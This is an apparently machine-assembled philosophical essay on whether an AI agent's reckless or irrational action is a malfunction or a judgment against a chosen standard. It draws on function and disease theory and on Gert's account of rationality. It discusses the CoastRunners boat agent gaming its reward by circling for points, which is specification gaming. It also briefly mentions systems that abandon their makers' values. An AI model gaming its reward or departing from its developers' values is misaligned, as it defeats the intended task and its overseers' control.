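# Whether an artificial agent's irrational or high-risk action is a malfunction or a choice that others judge

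## What is being asked when an agent's action is called irrational or faulty

An artificial agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and selects actions, usually to pursue an objective that its developers gave it or trained it towards. Examples include game-playing programs and software that places orders for a company. When such a system does something reckless or senseless, people commonly say that it has malfunctioned, much as they would say that a fuse has blown. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the two cases are alike. Some think that facts about the machine can establish a fault, regardless of whether anyone approves of what it did. Others think that when people call an action a malfunction, they are comparing the machine with a standard that people chose and could have chosen differently.

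### Two cases

In December 2016 the AI company OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. It used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and an algorithm shifts its behaviour towards those that bring more reward. A reward function sets the amount of reward by assigning numbers to situations and actions. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that most people take the goal of the game to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the racing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

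The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It did not finish the course, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

None of the following accounts disputes what the boat did, but they differ on where the fault lies. OpenAI's title puts it in the reward function. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems went wrong, lists the episode as a system failure caused mainly by the AI. It gives the stage as "post-deployment", although OpenAI observed the behaviour in a research experiment. An article from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, describes the circling as an "out-of-the-box strategy" that outscored humans. DeepMind (2020), another AI company,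 explained that the reward for hitting targets had changed the optimal policy, where a policy is the rule that determines an agent's action in every situation. By that account, the boat was doing the best it could under the reward it had. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) presents the case to students as an example of specification gaming, in which a system exploits the design of its reward in a way nobody intended.

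In the other case, which is invented, a company gives a purchasing agent a budget of £10,000, and the agent stakes all of it on one deal that returns £30,000 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The expected value, the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities, is 0.4 × £30,000 + 0.6 × £0 = £12,000. That is £2,000 more than the agent paid, but the company has a 0.6 probability of losing the whole budget. If it does lose the budget, the finance director may say that the agent is broken and the developer may answer that the deal was worth more than it cost, even if they agree on every figure.

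### What the words mean

A word or claim is evaluative if it expresses approval or disapproval. "The boat did badly" is evaluative, while "the boat did not cross the line" only describes what happened. Many ordinary words both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call the concepts behind them thick, in contrast to thin ones such as "bad". *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Väyrynen 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists "imprudent", "selfish" and "cruel" as examples. It explains that calling an action bad tells us hardly anything about what the action was like, whereas an action can count as selfish only if the person gave herself a certain priority over others. "Reckless" also looks thick, since calling someone reckless means they ran a large risk and expresses disapproval of it. Much of the dispute is about whether "faulty" and "irrational" are thick too.

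If they do, two observers could agree on the description and still disagree on the verdict. The blog post *Descriptive and Evaluative Meaning* (2005) gives the stock example of two people who agree about all the qualities of a wine but disagree about whether those qualities make it good. The finance director and the developer may be disagreeing in this way. A non-evaluative definition of "faulty" would let them settle the question by establishing facts alone.

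Not everything that goes wrong is irrational. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish the irrational from the arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they break norms of reason that apply to them. No such norms apply to a toaster, which makes it arational, so a toaster that burns the bread is faulty but not irrational.

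Whether an artificial agent can be called irrational or merely faulty depends partly on what "rational" means. Hofweber and colleagues note that people often use the word simply to express approval of a system that does what it is supposed to do. In that thin sense, "irrational" is close to "not working properly", and the boat agent could be called irrational. In the fuller sense that we usually apply to people, the word concerns internal states such as beliefs, and whether the behaviour arose from them in the proper way. OpenAI reported the boat's movements and score, which don't establish whether the agent had any such states.

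The same paper argues that further training can turn a language model's internal states into beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, because truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs. When a model is trained only to predict how text continues, the standard for its internal states is how well they help to predict the text, and a false state might meet that standard perfectly. If developers then train the model further and reward truthful answers, truth can become part of the standard for its states, and so the states can become beliefs. The argument assumes that the states represent the world at all, which is contested.

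Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare the difficulty to the one social scientists face when deciding whether strange behaviour in another culture should be called irrational. They recommend a pragmatic, pluralist approach, under which some puzzling behaviour of language models is better explained in non-rational terms.

Calling an action a malfunction raises none of these questions about beliefs. A thing malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, or does it with unwanted side effects. This definition follows *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014), which calls the first case a dysfunction and the second a misfunction. A kettle dysfunctions if it stays cold, and misfunctions if it boils the water but gives its owner a shock. Facts about the kettle may not be enough to establish what it is "supposed to"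 do or which effects are "unwanted", so the definition does not by itself settle whether malfunction is a value-free notion.

Here, a defect is a property that makes an agent fail a test it is required to pass. Whether an agent has a defect therefore depends on the test. The boat agent, for example, comfortably passes a test of scoring more points than human players but fails a test of finishing the course.

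Risk is separate from irrationality. A patient whose disease will certainly kill her within a month may accept an operation that kills one patient in five and cures the rest. She takes a large risk, but few people would call her irrational. Conversely, Hofweber and colleagues give the example of someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not. If that person gives one answer and then the other in idle conversation, the behaviour is irrational, but nothing is at stake. So the size of the purchasing agent's possible loss does not on its own show that the agent reasoned badly.

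### Applying a standard and adopting one

When someone calls an action faulty, irrational or too risky, they are comparing it with a standard. Two questions about standards are easy to confuse. The first is whether facts alone are enough to apply a given standard to a case, and the second is whether they are enough to determine which standard to adopt.

Dog shows separate the question of whether something meets a standard from the question of whether the standard is a good one. At the Westminster show in New York, as the blog post *Dogs and evaluation* describes it, the judge of the final round compares each dog with the written standard for its own breed, rather than directly with the other dogs, and picks the one that best meets its standard. Given the standard, much of this is a matter of fact, such as whether a dog is over the permitted height. Measuring the dog can't settle whether the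 breed ought to have that height limit. The philosopher J. L. Mackie drew the same distinction in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He denied that there are objective values, but granted that once people have fixed a sufficiently definite standard, it is true or false that a thing meets it.

A person can also apply a standard without endorsing it. According to *Descriptive and Evaluative Meaning*, evaluation need not guide action, and "dispassionate evaluation" is not a contradiction. For example, an inspector may correctly report that a machine fails a regulation she thinks is silly.

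In both running cases, whether the agent did well depends on the standard applied. The boat agent fails under the standard "finish the course" but does better than people under "score as many points as possible in the game". The purchasing agent did well under "take any deal whose expected value exceeds its price" but badly under "never stake the whole budget on one deal". The game log and the figures for the deal are enough to apply these standards, but they contain no reason for using one rather than another. What the developers intended is also a fact, but the claim that their intention should set the standard needs its own argument, since the game's own scoring or the interests of the people affected might count instead.

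Which standard to apply to an agent is a different question from whether the agent fails it, and the second may be entirely factual even though people chose the standard. Critics who confuse the two may conclude that the verdict "faulty" is a matter of opinion. Engineers may make the opposite mistake and conclude that the verdict involves no values because they can check for the fault automatically, but an automatic check shows only that the standard is easy to apply.

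### Malfunction and choice

An agent's action can be both a malfunction and a choice. "Choice" here can mean simply an action that follows from the agent's aims, whatever one thinks about machine consciousness. Calling an action a choice in this sense describes where it came from, while calling it a malfunction compares it with a standard. For example, a chess player who slides a knight along a diagonal in order to win has made a choice and has also broken a rule.

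The boat agent fits both descriptions. Its circling followed from the reward its training had steered it towards, but breached the standard its developers had in mind. Floridi and colleagues argue similarly that a program that fails to carry out its makers' intended function may be working correctly for a design they did not intend. They infer that such failures are errors of design, and that software as such cannot dysfunction. de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, object that this credits engineers with complete control over what a machine does. They argue that software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault in it, and that so many parties help write and run it that it can perform badly even when neither a hardware failure nor a design error is to blame. Neither position treats malfunction and choice as mutually exclusive. They disagree about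 whether the fault can lie in the software itself or only in its design.

Some failures are not choices even in the modest sense. Suppose the purchasing agent selects a stake of £1,000 and a broken payment module adds a zero. The company has again put £10,000 on one deal, but this time the action does not follow from the agent's aims. The payment record looks the same in both cases, so the company cannot tell from the bad result alone whether the agent chose the £10,000 stake or the payment module caused it.

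### No agreed definition of rationality

*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of the literature, found no unified definition of a rational agent, even though AI textbooks describe the field as the construction of rational agents. Researchers have borrowed from economics, where an agent is irrational if it fails to maximise expected utility (the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are) or has inconsistent preferences. They have also borrowed from philosophy, where irrationality usually means having unjustified or inconsistent beliefs and actions, and from psychology, where researchers still dispute whether human biases count as irrational. Chater (2025), in *Foundations of Rationality*, likewise calls rationality one of the most central and least well-defined concepts in cognitive science.

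Even within AI, the survey distinguishes several goals that are all called rationality, and an agent can meet one without meeting another. Perfect rationality means maximising expected utility with every action. Calculative rationality means eventually finding the choice that would have been best, possibly too late to use it. Bounded rationality means accepting the first option that is good enough. Bounded optimality means doing as well as any agent could with the same computing resources.

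Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi then take perfect rationality as their yardstick and collect behaviour that falls short of it and is nevertheless sometimes optimal. Their examples include:

- Shortcuts under limited resources. To catch a ball, a robot could calculate every possible trajectory. It could also keep its gaze on the ball and run, as professional athletes do, and then it needs to know only the angle of gaze.
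- Random actions. A reinforcement learning agent that always takes the best action it knows will never discover a better one, so developers make it act at random some of the time.
- Giving up expected gain. An agent facing an unpredictable opponent may choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, although another action has a higher average.
- Human biases. A learning agent that compares options with one another, a habit often regarded as irrational in people, can outperform one that only calculates the value of each, if the environment is noisy enough.

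Each example involves two standards. A random move fails the standard "take the action with the highest expected utility now", but the practice of making such moves meets the standard "earn the most reward in the long run". The word "irrational" alone does not specify which standard is meant. Once the standard is specified, the apparent paradox that irrationality is sometimes rational disappears.

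The survey's treatment of language models is more contentious. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi hold that when a model contradicts itself or invents a fact, it may be behaving rationally under its own objective, which is to predict the next word. In their view, people perceive the behaviour as irrational because they assess the output as they would human speech, and the problem is "a misalignment in the objectives rather than a failure in reasoning". This seems right as a warning against assuming that a model was built to do what its users want. But judging the behaviour rational depends on treating next-word prediction as the objective that counts. They also note that later training can modify that objective, and that good prediction alone is the goal in virtually no use of language models. Judging a model's rationality by its original objective therefore involves choosing a standard, just as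 judging it by truthfulness would.

### Four views

The dispute is about where the standard for an artificial agent comes from, and whether "faulty" or "irrational" has a non-evaluative definition once that standard is in place. On the functional view, an action is faulty when the agent fails to serve the purpose set by its design, history or use. On the harm view, an action is irrational when it tends to harm the agent or others without a benefit that makes up for the harm. On the coherence view, the standard lies within the agent, and an action is irrational when it conflicts with the agent's own preferences and beliefs. On the community view, calling an action irrational expresses a standard that some group of people has adopted, and facts about the agent alone could never select that standard.

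## The view that a fault is a failure to perform a function

On the functional view, a thing is faulty when it has a function and cannot perform it. The view is appealing because it fits cases like an assassin's gun that jams. Almost everybody will be glad that it jammed, but the gun has still malfunctioned, and an armourer who opens it will find the same bent spring whether or not she wanted it to fire. If facts alone settle what a thing's function is and whether it can perform it, this definition of a fault is non-evaluative.

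Checking whether a thing can perform its function is usually easier than explaining why it has that function. A mechanic can check whether a pump pumps, but would have more trouble explaining why pumping is its function when it also hums and warms the room.

### Where functions come from

A tool seems to get its function from the purpose its designer had in mind. A can opener is designed to open cans, so it has failed if it can't. But hearts seem to have functions too, and biologists do not attribute those functions to a designer.

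Larry Wright proposed in *Functions* (1973) that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. The survey chapter *Function and Teleology* shows how this applies to both artefacts and organisms. Manufacturers put windscreen wipers on cars because the wipers can clear water. Hearts are in bodies because natural selection favoured animals whose hearts pumped blood. The thumping noise a heart makes does not explain why there are hearts, so it is only a side effect.

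Wright's formula, however, counts too many effects as functions. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a leaking laboratory hose whose gas knocks out the scientist before he can mend the leak. The leak is still there because it knocks him out, but hardly anyone would call that its function.

Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) defends an account that requires a more specific history. Roughly, an item can get what she calls a proper function in two ways. It may, like a heart, be a copy of earlier items that did something, and exist because they did it. Or it may be produced by something that has its own function and normally performs it by making such items. A newly invented tool has no ancestors, but it gets a function in this second way because its inventor had a purpose.

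Because a thing's function comes from its history, it can have a function that it is unable to perform. A diseased heart is still for pumping, and a broken can opener is still for opening cans. Millikan accepts an odd consequence of this. If scattered molecules came together by chance and formed an exact double of you, the double's heart would pump, but pumping would not be its function, because it would have the wrong history, and so the heart could not malfunction either. Millikan compares a thing's present features to the red of litmus paper, which reliably indicates acid but is not what makes something acidic. If she is right, nobody could tell that an artificial agent is faulty from its program alone. Two identical programs, one built to win boat races and the other to test how boats survive collisions, would have different functions and so different faults.

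In *Functional analysis* (1975), Cummins rejected the assumption that naming a thing's function is meant to explain why it is there. On his account, scientists explain what a system can do by breaking the task down into simpler things its parts can do, and a part's function is its contribution to the whole. Millikan illustrates this with the water cycle, in which clouds have the function of producing rain even though they have no purpose.

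This account has trouble explaining failure. Cummins holds that if something functions as a pump in a system, it must be capable of pumping. So a heart that cannot pump no longer has a function in the body that it could fail to perform. We can say that the body has lost a capacity, but calling the loss a failure means comparing the body with a standard, such as what other bodies can do. What counts as a contribution also depends on which capacity of which system the investigator chooses to explain. The heart's thumping, for example, contributes in an account of how doctors detect faulty valves.

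### Disease as a matter of fact

The longest debate about whether malfunction is a matter of fact concerns disease. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), Boorse proposed a definition of disease meant to require only biology and statistics. It uses a reference class, an age group of one sex of a species, such as women in their twenties. Each organ or process makes a typical contribution to survival and reproduction in that class, and a person has a disease if some part of her makes its contribution less efficiently than is typical. Bigelow and Pargetter, in *Functions*, class this account among "goal theories" because it defines a function by its contribution to goals. Boorse allowed that values determine whether a disease is worth treating, but not whether a condition is a disease.

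He had already drawn a comparison with machines in *On the Distinction between Disease and Illness* (1975). A Volkswagen is in perfect mechanical condition when it conforms to its designer's specification. People's interests shaped the design, but its content is a matter of fact once production starts. Fitting a high-performance carburettor may make the car better, but it does not put the Volkswagen in better condition. The functional view of artefacts is at its most persuasive here, since designers need value judgements to choose the specification, but an inspector needs only facts to check a car against it.

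Elselijn Kingma objected in *What Is It to Be Healthy?* (2007) that biology does not determine the reference classes. If heavy drinkers were a reference class, a scarred liver would be typical of the class and therefore healthy. Boorse groups people by age and sex but not by how much they drink, and Kingma argued that he has no value-free reason for stopping there. The same difficulty arises for artificial agents. If every agent trained on CoastRunners ends up circling in the lagoon, then circling is typical of such agents, and comparing one with its peers would not reveal a fault. Software agents also do not normally have survival and reproduction as goals, so only the Volkswagen comparison in Boorse's account applies easily to them.

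In *The Concept of Mental Disorder* (1992), Jerome Wakefield defined a disorder as a "harmful dysfunction", which requires both a factual judgement and a value judgement. A dysfunction is the failure of some mechanism in a person to do what natural selection designed it to do, which Wakefield took to be a matter of fact. Whether the dysfunction is harmful depends on the standards of the person's culture. The factual requirement allows critics of psychiatry to argue that a diagnosis is false and not just offensive. In the nineteenth century, for example, an American physician claimed that slaves who ran away had a disease, which he named drapetomania. Slave owners no doubt regarded running away as harmful, but no mechanism in the slaves had failed, so they had no disorder by Wakefield's definition. Thomas Szasz, who held that verdicts of mental illness enforce social norms, could condemn the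 diagnosis but could not contrast it with a correct one in this way. Bernard Gert and Charles Culver put harm, rather than dysfunction, at the centre of their definition.

Scott Lilienfeld and Lori Marino attacked the factual half in *Mental Disorder as a Roschian Concept* (1995). They argued that many mental abilities are by-products of evolution rather than traits it selected for. Writing, for example, is too recent for natural selection to have produced a mechanism for reading, yet clinicians recognise reading disorders. Some conditions regarded as disorders may also be responses that evolution did select, such as intense fear in the face of danger. They also argued that selected traits vary by degree, with no natural point at which low performance becomes failure. They concluded that "disorder" has no defining conditions and that people apply it to whatever sufficiently resembles the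 standard examples, as the psychologist Eleanor Rosch had found for everyday categories such as "bird".

Wakefield replied, most fully in *Evolutionary versus Prototype Analyses of the Concept of Disorder* (1999), that the example of reading supports him. Someone who cannot read because they never went to school has no disorder. Clinicians diagnose a reading disorder only when they suspect the failure of an underlying mechanism that evolution selected for another task. He also held that a response working as evolution designed it is not a disorder, however unpleasant it is, and that a distinction can be real even if its boundary is blurred, like the one between day and night.

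The reply about reading is good, because resemblance alone does not explain why clinicians distinguish people who were never taught to read from people with dyslexia. But it makes the verdict depend on facts about evolutionary history that we often cannot discover. We may be unable to find out whether a certain level of anxiety once helped our ancestors, even if the question has a true answer. The corresponding facts about most artefacts are much easier to find, since we can ask the designers or read the documents they left.

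### Calling a drill broken

Franssen argues in *The normativity of artefacts* (2006) that people who call a drill malfunctioning commit themselves to the claim that it has features that give a person a reason not to use it for drilling. The reason applies only to the use for which the thing was designed. A burnt-out iron makes a better paperweight than a working one, because nobody needs it for ironing. The reason also doesn't have to be decisive, since a bank robber whose gun has jammed may still succeed by threatening people with it.

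Franssen adds conditions that narrow the definition. An artefact comes with a use plan, an explicit or tacit account of the circumstances and skills needed to use it. A twelve-year-old has a reason not to drive a car to school even if the car works perfectly, and a torch with flat batteries is useless but not broken. The object must also be of the relevant kind by design, so a sugar cube does not count as a malfunctioning aeroplane.

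On this account, "malfunctioning" is evaluative because it concerns what people have reason to do. Franssen thinks that even "this is a drill" is partly evaluative, since it gives people a reason to believe that the thing would be useful for making holes. But the evaluation is instrumental. Saying that a jammed gun gives the assassin a reason not to use it for shooting does not imply that anybody should be shot. Franssen notes that the duty not to kill one's neighbour has nothing to do with the quality of the knife. Someone who detests an agent's purpose can therefore agree with its owner that it is malfunctioning. The verdict on the assassin's gun looked like plain fact because, once the purpose is given, whether the gun's features suit it is largely a factual question.

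Franssen also considers statements such as "the agent ought to have kept some money back". He thinks they are mistaken if taken literally, because artefacts do not act for reasons. He interprets them as claims that the speaker was justified in expecting a certain performance, either by evidence, such as tests, or by a promise from the maker or seller. The company with the purchasing agent may have a salesman's assurance that the agent avoids large stakes, without test results to support it. If the agent then stakes the whole budget, the company can complain of a broken promise even though it had little evidence for its expectation. Houkes (2006), in *Knowledge of artefact functions*, argues that people know what an artefact is for mainly through testimony. Designers tell users how they ought to use things, and users mostly believe them.

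Franssen took no position on whether there are normative facts, meaning facts about what people ought to do or have reason to do. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* (2009), Baker argued that malfunctions are as much a part of the world as telephones. She defined a malfunction as an artefact's failure to perform its intended function when a competent operator tries to use it for that function in the conditions it was designed for. The function must also be physically possible. So a computer does not malfunction when a two-year-old fails to operate it, nor does a perpetual motion machine when it stops.

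Baker accepts that nothing could malfunction in a world without minds, because nothing would have an intended function, but she denies that this makes malfunctions any less real. Debts also depend on minds, and a borrower cannot get rid of one by thinking about it differently. Her opponents hold that, strictly speaking, the world contains only particles in various arrangements, and that talk of artefacts is a way of describing them. Baker thinks an object ceased to exist when the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, while her opponents think some particles were rearranged and only our interests make this a malfunction.

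She has a good answer to the argument that malfunction must be a matter of opinion because it depends on people. But her definition refers to "the" intended function, as if there were always exactly one. The boat agent malfunctioned by her definition if its intended function was to finish the race. If someone else intended it to score points, the same definition could be applied just as carefully to find no malfunction.

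### Whether software can malfunction

Floridi and colleagues base their argument that software cannot dysfunction on a distinction between types and tokens. A token is an individual thing, such as the starter motor in a particular car, and its type is the model it belongs to. By their definition, a token dysfunctions if it performs its function less reliably or effectively than one justifiably expects of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable because it usually starts the car but fails when the gap lines up with the flywheel. A cracked windscreen wiper that leaves streaks is ineffective. A cheap dart gun that often misses does not dysfunction if other guns of the same model miss just as often.

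Their example of misfunction is a camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the user. A token, or individual item, misfunctions when using it has a side effect that gives people a reason not to use it and that normal tokens of its type do not have. A whole type can misfunction too, if a comparable type could do the same job without the side effect.

Floridi and colleagues prefer to treat the avoidance of harm as a constraint on how a thing performs its function, rather than as part of the function. If a camera's function were to take pictures without burning anyone, a camera hot enough to burn someone would dysfunction. But they argue that the list of harms to exclude would never end, so every statement of a function would have to finish with "and so on".

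Software differs from starter motors because its copies do not wear out separately. If a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but mistakenly writes one that adds them, every copy adds. No copy is less reliable than the others, so none of them dysfunctions, and the error is in the design. In 2008 an update to the online game EVE Online included a file with the same name as one that Windows needed to start, and thousands of computers would not start. Here too there was no normal copy to compare with the bad ones. Floridi and colleagues conclude that individual copies cannot misfunction either. They allow that a software type can misfunction in a loose sense, as when one word processor restarts during an operation that a rival performs without trouble, but they trace this to design as well.

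These definitions depend partly on norms, because they ask whether people "justifiably" expect something and whether they have a "reason not to use" it. For example, Floridi and colleagues do not say that petrol cars misfunction when they pollute, because a petrol engine cannot avoid polluting and a comparable alternative would take extraordinary effort. They expect this to change as clean cars become widely available at similar cost, so the same car with the same exhaust could then count as misfunctioning. In their view, the evaluation stays the same but the level of abstraction changes, meaning the level of description at which people assess the car. Either way, someone who examined only the car would miss the change.

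The argument rests on the assumption that engineers have complete control, which de Haas and Houkes deny. It also rests on what they call "self-containedness", the assumption that the software is a single closed unit, which they reject too. If both assumptions held, any failure not caused by the hardware would be a design error, and the engineers would be to blame for it. In a summary of the paper, de Haas adds that the questions of what failed, why, and who could have foreseen it generally have no single, clear answer.

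Complete control is even less plausible for trained agents, because the developers write a training program and the training then produces the policy. It is also harder to say what the type is. Suppose a developer runs the same training program fifty times, changing only the random numbers that start each run. Forty-nine agents finish the race and one circles in the lagoon. Every copy of the circling agent also circles, so it does not dysfunction compared with its copies. But it performs much worse than one would expect compared with the other forty-nine products of the same design, like a starter motor with missing teeth. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that one can draw the line between type and token differently at other levels of abstraction. If the type is the training program, their own definition allows a trained agent to dysfunction.

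### The function of a trained model

A trained model's function could come from what its developers intended, from the reward used in training, or from what its users want it for. Whether the boat agent malfunctioned depends on which of these defines its function.

The boat agent failed to do what its developers intended, and one might compare it with a Volkswagen that departs from its specification. But the specification they gave the training algorithm was the game's score, and the agent scored very well. Floridi and colleagues distinguish whether a program satisfies its specification from whether the specification captures what its makers wanted. The agent satisfied a specification that didn't capture what its makers wanted, which is why OpenAI could reasonably call the reward function faulty.

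The training reward is the closest thing in the agent's past to natural selection. The circling became a habit because it earned points, much as hearts spread because they pumped blood. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Millikan's theory can give functions to the products of selection within a single lifetime. If reinforcement learning is selection of this kind, scoring points is a function of the circling, and the agent performed it better than human players do. But Millikan's theory also allows a tool to inherit a function from its maker's purpose, and the researchers' purpose was to produce an agent that races. So the agent may have two proper functions, scoring points and racing, and perform only the first. And since a model can learn goals that differ from its training reward, the reward may not describe what the agent is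 pursuing.

The agent is useless to someone who wants a computer opponent to race against, but ideal for a lecturer who wants to show students what a badly chosen reward can do. The lecturer would be disappointed by a version that raced properly. Franssen and Floridi and colleagues would probably disregard the lecturer's purpose, because they limit malfunction to a thing's proper function, so a telephone that makes a bad doorstop is not a malfunctioning doorstop. That limit is workable for a boat-racing agent but less helpful for a general-purpose language model, which people use for legal drafting, companionship and many purposes that its developers never listed.

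Eric Schulz and Peter Dayan's *Computational Psychiatry for Computers* (2020) offers a more precise way to identify where an artificial decision-maker goes wrong. Computational psychiatry explains mental illness by analysing the decision problems people face and how they solve them, and Schulz and Dayan apply its methods to machines. They analyse a system at several levels, including the problem it is solving, the procedure it uses and the machinery that carries out the procedure. They pay particular attention to systems that have adapted to one environment and then meet another, and to the shortcuts that every system with limited resources needs but that sometimes mislead it. In the running cases, the broken payment module that adds a zero to the purchasing agent's stake is a fault in the machinery. The boat agent's procedure worked well, but the problem it was solving was the wrong one.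 That judgment depends on having already decided that the right problem was how to win the race.

Catalogues of machine disorders also depend on a standard of proper function that they do not supply. The most elaborate, Nell Watson and Ali Hessami's *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), describes 32 disorders, grouped and named by analogy with psychiatric diagnoses. They include confabulation, in which a model produces plausible falsehoods, and conditions in which a system replaces the values its makers gave it with others. A shared vocabulary can help engineers recognise a pattern they have met before, but it does not establish that the pattern is a disorder. A system that abandons its makers' values is disordered only if those are the values it is supposed to have. Wakefield could appeal to natural selection to supply the standard for human disorders. The corresponding appeal for machines is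 to their makers' intentions, and whether those should be decisive is part of the dispute.

A defender of the functional view can stipulate that the developer's intention always decides what counts as a fault. Verdicts would then be factual wherever the intention is clear, though some would be unwelcome. If a company designs a chatbot to keep people talking for as long as possible, the chatbot works perfectly when it does so and is faulty when it suggests going to bed. The defender can accept this, just as people accept that an assassin's gun is faulty if it fails to fire. But the rule needs a justification. One might say that developers make the promises about their products, or that users need something fixed to rely on. These are reasons to think the rule is fair or useful, and they do not follow from facts about the machine.

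Alternatively, the defender can refuse to choose. Millikan has called it pointless to argue over the one correct analysis of function, and thinks it matters more how clear and useful the various notions are. The defender could then say that the boat agent malfunctioned as a racer and functioned well as a collector of points. Both statements are factual, and they do not conflict. This seems the most defensible form of the functional view, but it gives up the unqualified verdict "it malfunctioned". Someone deciding whether to withdraw an agent from use needs to know which of its functions matters, which the qualified verdicts do not settle. The question did not come up with the assassin's gun, because the gun had the same function whether one went by its designer, its user or the history of such guns.

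Agreeing on an agent's function may not settle whether it malfunctioned. Suppose the company and the developer both say that the purchasing agent is for making profitable deals, and it stakes the £10,000 and loses. The loss alone does not show a dysfunction. As Floridi and colleagues point out, a well-functioning anti-aircraft missile sometimes misses, but it must be capable of hitting. Even an agent that assessed every deal perfectly would lose this one six times in ten. If the company objects that it never wanted the whole budget staked on one deal, it is adding a constraint on how the agent performs its function, like the requirement that a camera not burn its user. Whether the agent misfunctioned then depends on whether stakes of that size give the company a reason not to use it, which depends on how bad losing everything would be for the company.

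## The view that an irrational action is one that tends to cause harm

The harm view defines an irrational action by its likely effects on people, regardless of what the agent was designed to do. The American philosopher Bernard Gert developed a detailed version over more than thirty years, most fully in *Morality: Its Nature and Justification* (1998). He was writing about people, and he aimed to describe the ordinary meaning of "irrational" rather than improve on it.

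### Gert's definition

Gert starts with five harms: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. As the book-review site Wordtrade summarises his account, an action is irrational if, without an adequate reason, it causes the agent one of these harms or significantly increases the risk of one. It is normally irrational to stay in the path of a speeding truck to win a one-dollar bet, but saving a child is an adequate reason to jump in front of it.

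For Gert, a reason is a belief that the action will help someone avoid one of the five harms or gain greater consciousness, ability, freedom or pleasure. Chang illustrates this with root canal treatment in *Two Conceptions of Reasons for Action*. Having the treatment just to put off grading papers would be irrational, because the treatment hurts and the grading is a trivial pain. But it is rational if the alternative is the agony of losing one's teeth one by one.

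Only harm to the agent can make her action irrational, but a benefit to anyone can justify that harm. Gert calls this the hybrid character of rationality. The strength of a reason depends on how much harm it would avoid or how much good it would bring, not on who benefits. This explains why people regard a firefighter who dies saving strangers as heroic. If only benefits to oneself counted as reasons, her sacrifice would be irrational.

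Reasons are different from motives. A man may ruin his health to hurt a rival, and his hatred explains why he did it. But the rival's suffering is not a benefit to anybody, so the prospect of it can't make the action rational. Likewise, wanting something is not in itself a reason to pursue it, although the pleasure of getting it may be.

Benefits to others can make a sacrifice rationally permissible but not required, so someone who ignores a charity's appeal because she can't be bothered is not irrational. Gert also accepted the more disconcerting consequence that vandals who are sure they won't be caught are not irrational when they harm others for no reason. They are acting immorally, but he did not want "irrational" to contain a hidden moral judgement.

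He defined irrational action first because he thought rational actions have nothing in common except that they are not irrational. Wearing pink and cheering for a team are both rational in this sense, even when done on a whim. So a person can often rationally choose any of several incompatible actions. If rationality instead means maximising expected utility, any choice short of the best option is a failure.

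Gert also thought that calling an action irrational means it should not be done. No one responsible for their actions would seriously ask "Why shouldn't I act irrationally?" So he tested any definition by asking whether it could ever lead someone to advise a person she cares about to act irrationally. Suppose a man's strongest desire is to cut off his own hand. A definition based only on satisfying desires would make it irrational for him to hold back, but a friend would still advise him to hold back.

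Gert also distinguished objective from personal irrationality, as Stratton-Lake (2005) explains in *Common Morality*, a review of Gert's book of the same name. An action is objectively irrational if it will or probably will harm the agent and there is no objectively adequate reason for it. It is personally irrational if the agent believes it will harm her and does not believe there is an adequate reason for it. If a woman drinks from a water bottle that a stranger has secretly poisoned, her action is objectively but not personally irrational. If she drinks ordinary water that she believes is poisoned, and has no reason to want to die, her action is personally but not objectively irrational.

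### The case for a factual list

The definition looks factual because each harm on the list can be observed or predicted. Engineers can estimate whether a bridge will collapse under a lorry, and doctors can say whether the driver would survive, without approving or disapproving of anything.

Gert also denied that the list reflected his own preferences. He held that all rational people avoid the five harms and keep the corresponding goods unless they have a reason not to. Other things that everyone regards as good or bad, such as health and punishment, get their value from items on the list. Although a kennel club can change its height limit for a breed, on Gert's account no group of people could rationally decide to stop minding pain.

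Gert and the psychiatrist Charles Culver used the same harms to define a malady, their general term for diseases, injuries and other conditions in which something is wrong with a person. Brülde (2003) reports in *The Concept of Mental Disorder* that they held that a person has a malady if she is suffering a harm, or has an increased risk of suffering one, without a "distinct sustaining cause". Such a cause is something outside the person whose removal stops the harm almost immediately. A tight shoe is one example, so sore feet in tight shoes are not a malady. A broken toe is a malady even if a falling brick broke it, because taking the brick away does not stop the pain. Their definition can be applied without knowing anything about evolution, unlike Wakefield's, which requires an evolved mechanism to have failed.

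A malady requires harm, so being unusual is not enough. Gert (1992), in *A Sex Caused Inconsistency in DSM-III-R*, used this principle to criticise the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. The manual's general definition of mental disorder, which Gert defended, required suffering or an increased risk of harm, but the manual treated deviance alone as sufficient for a paraphilia, a disorder of sexual interest. By the same principle, an artificial agent that was eccentric but harmless would not qualify for a diagnosis.

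Brülde thinks the account draws the boundary in the wrong place. Someone with a phobia of dogs may panic near a dog and recover as soon as it leaves, which seems to make the dog a distinct sustaining cause, yet most people regard a phobia as a disorder. Ordinary grief, by contrast, seems to count as a malady, because a bereavement is a past event that nobody can remove and so can hardly be what sustains the grief. Culver and Gert did not want to count grief as a malady. Someone might answer the first objection by pointing out that the tendency to panic remains after the dog has gone, but that requires considering the person's disposition as well as the episode of panic.

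### Whether "harm" is evaluative

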